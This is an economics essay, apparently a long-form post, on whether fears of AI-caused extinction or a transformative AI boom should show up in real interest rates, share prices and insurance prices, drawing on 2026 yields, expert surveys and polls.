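In Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, Nicholas Decker objects that growth can also mean better products instead of more of them. Televisions, for example, have become both cheaper and much better. If AI improves everything people buy, a dollar may bring more benefit in the future than it does now, so people would save more and interest rates would fall.

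Whether this happens depends on σ, the Ramsey rule's measure of how willing people are to shift spending over time. Suppose everything in the shops will be 30% better next year at the same price, and people will buy the same quantities. A dollar will buy better things, but people will need it less because they will already own better things.

| σ | Value of a dollar next year, compared with no improvement | Real interest rate |
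|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23% lower | 35% |
| 1 | the same | 4.2% |
| 2 | 14% higher | −8.6% |

The table uses a discount factor of 0.96 and assumes that the official price index misses the improvement. If statisticians counted the whole improvement, it would appear as ordinary growth and the usual rule would apply. Decker's conclusion therefore holds for better versions of existing goods only if σ is above 1. Economists' estimates of σ fall on both sides of 1, so he could be right, but the opposite result is at least as likely.

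Completely new goods are a stronger case for Decker, since they can keep an extra dollar as valuable as ever.

### Why share prices are ambiguous

Share prices could in principle distinguish extinction from a boom in which people still value extra money. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of making everyone 30 times richer next year and raising company dividends 30-fold. With logarithmic utility, an extra dollar would in that case be worth a thirtieth as much to people, so a bond would lose nearly all its value. A share would keep its value because it would pay 30 times as many dollars.

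With β at 0.96, a one-year bond would cost 86.7 cents today, almost the same as with a 10% chance of extinction. A claim on a dividend that is now $1 would cost 96 cents, compared with 86.4 cents with that chance of extinction.

Shareholders might not get the profits from transformative AI. Chow and colleagues point out that governments could nationalize a company that has it, and that some companies may promise to give away profits above a limit. The company that builds it may also be private, so its success wouldn't show up in any stock market index.

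Faster growth can lower share prices, because it raises the interest rate that investors use to value future dividends. The numbers in the table apply here too. If dividends and everyone's spending both grow by 30%, next year's dividend becomes 14% more valuable today when σ is 2, and 23% less valuable when σ is 0.5. One sentence in the 2023 draft gets this condition backwards, but the draft's example, with a σ of 0.1, is right.

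Fear can also raise the price of AI shares if workers buy them as insurance, as in Andrew Chen's *Hedging the Singularity*. Suppose a share pays $100 next year, or $200 if AI has halved ordinary people's spending. A worker who sees no chance of that would pay $96 for the share. A worker who sees a 5% chance would pay $110, because the $200 would come when money was worth twice as much to them. Even if this worker also saw a 5% chance of extinction, they would pay $106. An observer might mistake the higher price for optimism about AI.

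Share price movements around AI model releases reveal little about extinction. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) found that shares that usually move with AI news did better than those that don't at the time of 29 releases of leading models, and by a smaller margin at the time of 36 other releases. But Andrews and Farboodi found no clear reaction in the S&P 500 index or in Nvidia's shares. Together, these results suggest that a release changes investors' views about which companies will profit, but not the value of the market as a whole.

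### Real yields in 2026

Real yields have risen a lot since Chow and colleagues wrote their post. On July 30, 2026, the US government sold ten-year inflation-linked bonds at a real yield of 2.50%, according to Real Investment Advice's *Three Percent Real TIPS Yields* (2026). On August 20 it sold 30-year ones at 2.973%, the highest in nearly 25 years, according to TipsWatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026), though it sold no 30-year ones between 2001 and 2010.

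People who followed Chow and colleagues' suggestion to bet on higher real rates have probably made money. A bond bought at the end of 2022 that promised a single inflation-linked payment after 30 years would have lost roughly a quarter of its value after inflation by August 2026.

But these yields are far below what the theory predicts for transformative AI. In the forum post, Chow and colleagues fitted a line to past real rates and later growth in four countries. It links the 1.6% yield at the end of 2022 to growth of 2.6% a year over the next decade. A yield of 2.5% corresponds to growth of about 3.5%, which would be strong for the United States but not explosive. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (March 2026), Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations hadn't appeared in interest rates.

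Analysts mostly give other reasons for the rise. TipsWatch attributes this year's increase mainly to an inflation shock, though investors don't seem to expect high inflation to last. DoubleLine's *The Parallel Rise in Real and Nominal Yields* (2026) puts the yield on ordinary 30-year bonds at 5.17% this summer, only about 2.2 points above the inflation-linked yield. An inflation shock can still raise real yields if investors expect the central bank to keep interest rates high in response. Other analysts blame American deficits and the AI boom, but Haver Analytics points to similar pressure on rates in other countries.

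Central bankers disagree about how AI will affect interest rates. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, expects AI to raise the long-run real rate, because companies will borrow to invest in it and workers who expect higher wages will save less. He raised his estimate of that rate slightly in 2025. The Fed's chair, Kevin Warsh, thinks AI will hold down inflation by making production cheaper, which would allow lower rates for some time.

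Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) tested several of these explanations in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?* They studied the natural rate of interest, r*, which is the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed. Many estimates of r* have risen by about one percentage point since 2020, so the rise began before ChatGPT came out. Christensen and Rudebusch added up the changes in four daily estimates of r* over three-day windows around news about AI, government budgets and Federal Reserve meetings.

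Budget news accounts for about a fifth of the rise in the natural rate. The meetings account for none of it, although before 2020 they coincided with nearly all of the long decline in rates. The estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points around AI releases, so AI news makes the rise harder to explain. PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?* also finds that yields have tended to fall around major AI news. Christensen and Rudebusch call the rise a puzzle, though they note that their sample is short and the natural rate is hard to measure.

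Their total for AI is also only about a tenth of what Andrews and Farboodi's average would give. That average, a fall of a tenth of a point per release, adds up to about three points over 30 releases. Three-day windows would miss a decline that starts two or three weeks before a release, which may explain part of the difference. The rest could come from movements in the longer windows unrelated to AI.

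## How much can AI risk be read off prices?

Fear of extinction could explain some of the rise in real yields since 2022, but economists could detect that fear only if it were common among wealthy people.

In Fay and Gus's economy, the interest rate depends on the average extinction hazard, weighted by spending. Suppose people who account for 1% of all spending expect a 10% chance of extinction each year, and everyone else expects none. The average hazard is then 0.1%, which raises the real rate by 0.1 percentage points. This is close to the most these people could add, since flexible investment and limits on borrowing would make the effect smaller.

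Ten-year real yields rose by more than 2.5 percentage points between March and December 2022. Andrews and Farboodi had trouble distinguishing a fall of about 0.1 points from chance in their longer window, even when averaging over 30 AI model releases. To raise the rate by a full point, people with Fay's beliefs would need to account for 10% of all spending. They would then own about 3% of all wealth, or $16 trillion.

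Even if economists could detect a rise of 0.1 points, they couldn't tell whether it came from a few people expecting a 10% hazard or from everyone expecting 0.1%.

### Hazards in surveys

Surveys measure beliefs about the risk directly. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts from May and June 2026 of a catastrophe directly caused by AI in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The table shows the median expert's forecasts. The yearly figures are added here and assume that each risk is spread evenly from mid-2026.

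| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Per year | 0.22% | 0.21% | 0.14% |
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Per year | 0.02% | 0.04% | 0.03% |

If every investor agreed with the median expert about AI risk, expected rapid progress, and thought that any AI catastrophe would kill everyone, real interest rates would be only about 0.2 percentage points higher. Today's rates are therefore consistent with the median expert being right, and they are evidence only against much higher levels of risk.

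Most catastrophes that meet the survey's definition would leave survivors, and fear of those catastrophes can lower interest rates. For example, a 0.2% yearly chance of a disaster that kills a tenth of the population and cuts the survivors' spending by 40% lowers the real rate by about 0.1 percentage points with logarithmic utility, and by 1.2 points with a relative risk aversion of 4. Investors who agreed with the experts could therefore push yields in either direction.

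Economists would also need to know very precisely what the real rate would be without any fear of extinction. With the ten-year real yield at 2.5%, someone who puts that rate at 2% would infer a hazard of about 0.5% a year, while someone who puts it at 3% would infer a negative hazard.

Other expert surveys give higher numbers, but they ask about different events. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts judged that 18 of the 24 each had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years, which is at least about 2% a year. The study covers fraud and loss of privacy as well as weapons, so we can't treat these figures as chances of extinction.

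Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 30, 2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. If "likely" means a 50% chance over 50 years, these voters expect an extinction risk of 1.4% a year. If they accounted for 27% of spending and based their saving on that risk, they would raise the real interest rate by about 0.4 points.

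People who think extinction is likely probably don't save accordingly, since most of them don't even rank AI among their top issues. Only 6% of the voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and 25% thought extinction was likely but didn't name AI.

### Putting the missing pessimists back

If worried people have spent down their wealth, we can estimate how much influence they have lost. A group that has expected a 10% yearly hazard for ten years has about 35% of the wealth, relative to other people, that it would have had without that fear. We can correct for this by multiplying the group's weight by about 2.9. If the group now does 1% of all spending, the corrected average hazard is about 0.28% instead of 0.1%, which is still too small for economists to detect.

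The correction is smaller for people with milder fears. The multiplier is 1.2 for those who have expected a 2% hazard for ten years, and about 1.02 for those who agree with the median expert. Depletion therefore can't explain why yields don't seem to reflect fear of catastrophe unless people with extreme fears once held a large share of the world's wealth, and there is no sign that they did.

No multiplier can correct a price for people who don't bet or for bets that wouldn't be paid. If nobody has bet on a belief, the price contains no information about it to scale up, so an economist has to ask people what they think.

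Undoing the weighting by wealth may also be a mistake, since this weighting often makes prices more accurate. Siemroth (2014), in *Why prediction markets work*, describes a 2003 contest to forecast football games in which two entries copied prediction market prices. They came sixth and eighth out of almost 2,000. Siemroth explains such results with a model in which traders can research an event before betting on it. A trader with $100,000 to invest gains more from being right than a trader with $100, so richer traders do more research, and their trades also move the price more. In a numerical example, this research brings the price about ten percentage points closer to the truth on average.

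Siemroth notes that the argument can fail if people whose initial beliefs are more accurate have less money. This would happen with AI if Fay is right, because her belief makes her poorer. In the model, research is also worthwhile only because it improves the trader's bets. A billionaire who learned that extinction was likely would have a reason to spend more money but could not profit from betting on extinction, so wealth gives people little extra reason to study the question. Wealthy people have much more reason to study which AI companies will make money.

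### How far should low rates move us?

Chow and colleagues concluded from low real interest rates that either transformative AI is far off or markets are mistaken. Bayes' rule shows how much an estimate of AI risk depends on which explanation we favor.

Suppose someone starts with a 30% probability that transformative AI will arrive within ten years. They think that if it's further off than that, there is a 95% chance that rates will be low now. They also need to decide how likely low rates are if it is near. If they think informed investors would already have pushed rates up, they might say 20%. The probability that transformative AI is near, given low rates, is then

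(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.95) = 8%

If they think informed investors would have had little effect on rates, they might say 90%. The probability then falls only from 30% to 29%.

Two people who agree about everything else can therefore disagree greatly about how much low rates should reassure them. Someone who can't decide between 20% and 90% should average them to get 55% and then apply the rule, which lowers the probability to 20%.

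Transformative AI can raise interest rates before it arrives only if people with a lot of money realise it's coming and then act in a way that moves yields. The next table multiplies the chances of these two steps, ignoring other reasons why rates might be high.

| If AI is near, chance that wealthy people realise it | Chance that this raises rates | Chance that rates stay low | Probability that AI is near, given low rates |
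|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 19% | 8% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 25% |
| 90% | 10% | 91% | 29% |
| 10% | 90% | 91% | 29% |

According to the filtering argument, rates could stay low even if wealthy people realised that the danger was near, as in the third row. In the fourth row, few people with money were ever worried. We can learn little about AI risk from low rates in either case, so that conclusion doesn't depend on the filtering argument. It's enough to think that investors would be slow to notice the danger.

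Investors can be slow to react to a risk even when they would survive to collect on a bet. The S&P 500 reached a record high on February 19, 2020, almost four weeks after China locked down Wuhan, and then lost about a third of its value in just over a month. Anyone who had bet on a fall could have spent the winnings, so neither depletion nor non-payment explains the delay. But the delay lasted only weeks, and investors have been studying AI closely for years.

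The likelihood also depends on what kind of transformation people expect. If most wealthy people expected a boom that would make everyone much richer, rates would probably be far higher than they are. Fear of extinction would have to be very strong or very common to raise rates similarly. If Maresca's model on Marginal Revolution is right and an AI boom can lower yields, low rates are at least as likely when transformative AI is near as when it is far off, so they shouldn't reassure anyone.

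### Filtered out, or never convinced?

It still matters which explanation is right. If few wealthy people are worried yet, someone who expects transformative AI soon can bet on higher rates and profit when others come to agree. If the filtering argument is right, rates may never rise, even after others agree. We can't tell which explanation is right from low rates alone, but other observations could distinguish them.

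| What to look at | If worried people have lost influence over prices | If few people with money were ever worried | Data so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs by wealth | Worried people are poorer than others of the same age and pay, or many rich people are worried but prices don't move | Rich people are calm, and worried people are about as rich as similar people | Polls by income and politics |
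| Saving by belief | Worried people save less or avoid the relevant bets | Worried people save and invest like others | Small surveys on nuclear war, larger ones on job loss |
| Price reactions to AI news | Yields stay low even after rich investors become worried | Yields rise once rich investors become worried | Yields around model releases |
| Older savers' portfolios | Worried older people run down their savings faster | They draw on their savings as before | Pension and account records, without data on beliefs |

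Pollsters have come closest to measuring how beliefs vary with wealth. Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) found that 44% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and that opinions differed sharply by household income. These findings concern income rather than wealth, and harm in daily life rather than extinction. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about extinction rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Both groups saw the same news about AI, so some of the change probably reflects politics.

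The best recent data on how saving varies with belief are about jobs. The Boston Fed's *AI-related job-loss fears up sharply, more workers expect to save less* (2026) describes a survey that asked a panel of about 1,300 household heads about AI in December 2024 and again in December 2025. Workers became much more afraid of losing their jobs to AI, and more of them expected to save less, although in theory people who fear losing income should save more while they still have it. The researchers found that trouble affording things in 2025 added to the effect of the fear, which makes the two hard to separate. People's plans may also differ from what they later do.

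The same survey could ask about extinction, but a better test would follow people whose beliefs change. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk about AI risk before and after the event. Researchers could do this with a larger and more typical group, then check bank records a year later to see whether those who became more worried saved less.

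Once Anthropic's employees can sell most of their shares, researchers could also compare those who expect catastrophe with similarly paid colleagues who don't. If the worried employees spend their money much faster, that would support depletion.

To interpret price reactions, researchers would need to know when wealthy investors changed their minds. Andrews and Farboodi use forecasts from Metaculus, whose users may own very little. Yields did tend to fall more when forecasts moved further toward an earlier date, with a rank correlation of 0.5 to 0.6 for bonds of ten to twenty years over the shorter window, but the correlation was weak over the longer one. Trading in government bonds was about as heavy as usual around the releases. If worried and calm investors had been betting against each other, trading would probably have increased, so it seems more likely that investors with similar views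 changed them together.

Older savers are useful to study because most of them built up their wealth before anyone feared AI, so they haven't had time to lose it. They also have to decide when to claim their pensions, and a mistake can cost them a lot. An American due a state pension of $2,000 a month at 67 would get $1,400 by claiming at 62, or $2,480 by waiting until 70. Someone who waits from 62 to 70 misses $134,000 of payments and needs more than ten years after that to make it up. A 62-year-old who expects extinction within 15 years should therefore claim at once. Government records show when people claim, but researchers would have to ask them what they expect from AI and how healthy they are, since ill people have the same reason to claim early.

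### Which prices to watch

Filtering least affects claims that pay out before any catastrophe. Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause at least $100 billion in damage. If such an event happens, they put the chance that it happens by 2031 at one in four. Together, these estimates imply about a 16% chance of such an event by 2031. A contract that pays $1 at the end of 2031 if the event has happened by then would be worth about 13 cents to someone like Gus, and less to someone like Fay.

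We can mostly remove that difference by comparing the contract with a safe bond that pays $1 on the same date. Gus would pay 82 cents for the bond, and Fay would pay 48. If the event is equally likely whether or not humanity is about to go extinct, each would pay about 16% as much for the contract as for the bond.

Shorter-term contracts are better. Siemroth cites research by Page and Clemen, who found that prediction markets can be less accurate about distant events, because traders discount later gains and so trade less. A contract's wording also matters. In one survey, experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. In June 2026, soon after the survey closed, the US government stopped foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models. The models were already out, so this didn't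 count, and a trader who had correctly predicted that the government would step in could have lost the bet.

Insurance prices can reflect fears of disasters that leave survivors, because someone who fears a financial crash or a wave of cyberattacks expects to be alive to collect and would pay more for the insurance. The median expert expects cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 to be $70 billion if AI progress is rapid and $46 billion if it is slow, so insurers who came to expect rapid progress would have a reason to raise their prices. But disaster insurance can be cheap even when many people fear disaster, if a few optimists are willing to sell a lot of it, as in the model by Chen, Joslin and Tran. AI shares are harder to interpret than insurance, because in *Hedging the Singularity* households buy them partly as protection against losing income to AI.

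Changes in a price are more useful than its level. Over six weeks, Fay's wealth shrinks by only about 1% relative to Gus's, so a loss of wealth among worried people can't explain a jump in yields in the weeks around AI news. Government debt and the age of the population also change little over a few weeks, which removes two other causes that are hard to measure. But a change still reflects only how people with money have revised their views. If Fay's hazard doubled to 20% and people like her did 1% of spending, the rate would rise by only another 0.1 percentage points.

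A contract on extinction itself is at the bottom of the ranking, and the level of long-term real yields is near the bottom. That level can show that the people who do most of the spending don't expect extinction or a widely shared boom within a few years, but not whether they are right.

### Why high rates would tell us more

Filtering can keep a common belief out of yields, but it can't produce high yields when nobody with money is worried. High rates would therefore be stronger evidence of worry than low rates would be of its absence.

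In the example above, rates have a 5% chance of being high if transformative AI is more than ten years away. If they have an 80% chance of being high when AI is near, high rates raise the probability that it's near from 30% to 87%. If that chance is only 10%, high rates still raise the probability to 46%, but low rates lower it by just one point, because low rates were expected either way.

The 5% figure is too low if "high" includes rates that ordinary events can cause. Real rates were high in the early 1980s because the Federal Reserve was fighting inflation, and this year's rise has similar explanations. We also couldn't tell from high rates whether investors expected extinction or a boom. To count as evidence of either, rates would have to be well above what inflation, deficits and normal growth can explain. If people who account for half of all spending came to share Fay's fear, the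 real rate would rise by about 5.5 points, taking the ten-year real yield from 2.5% to about 8%.
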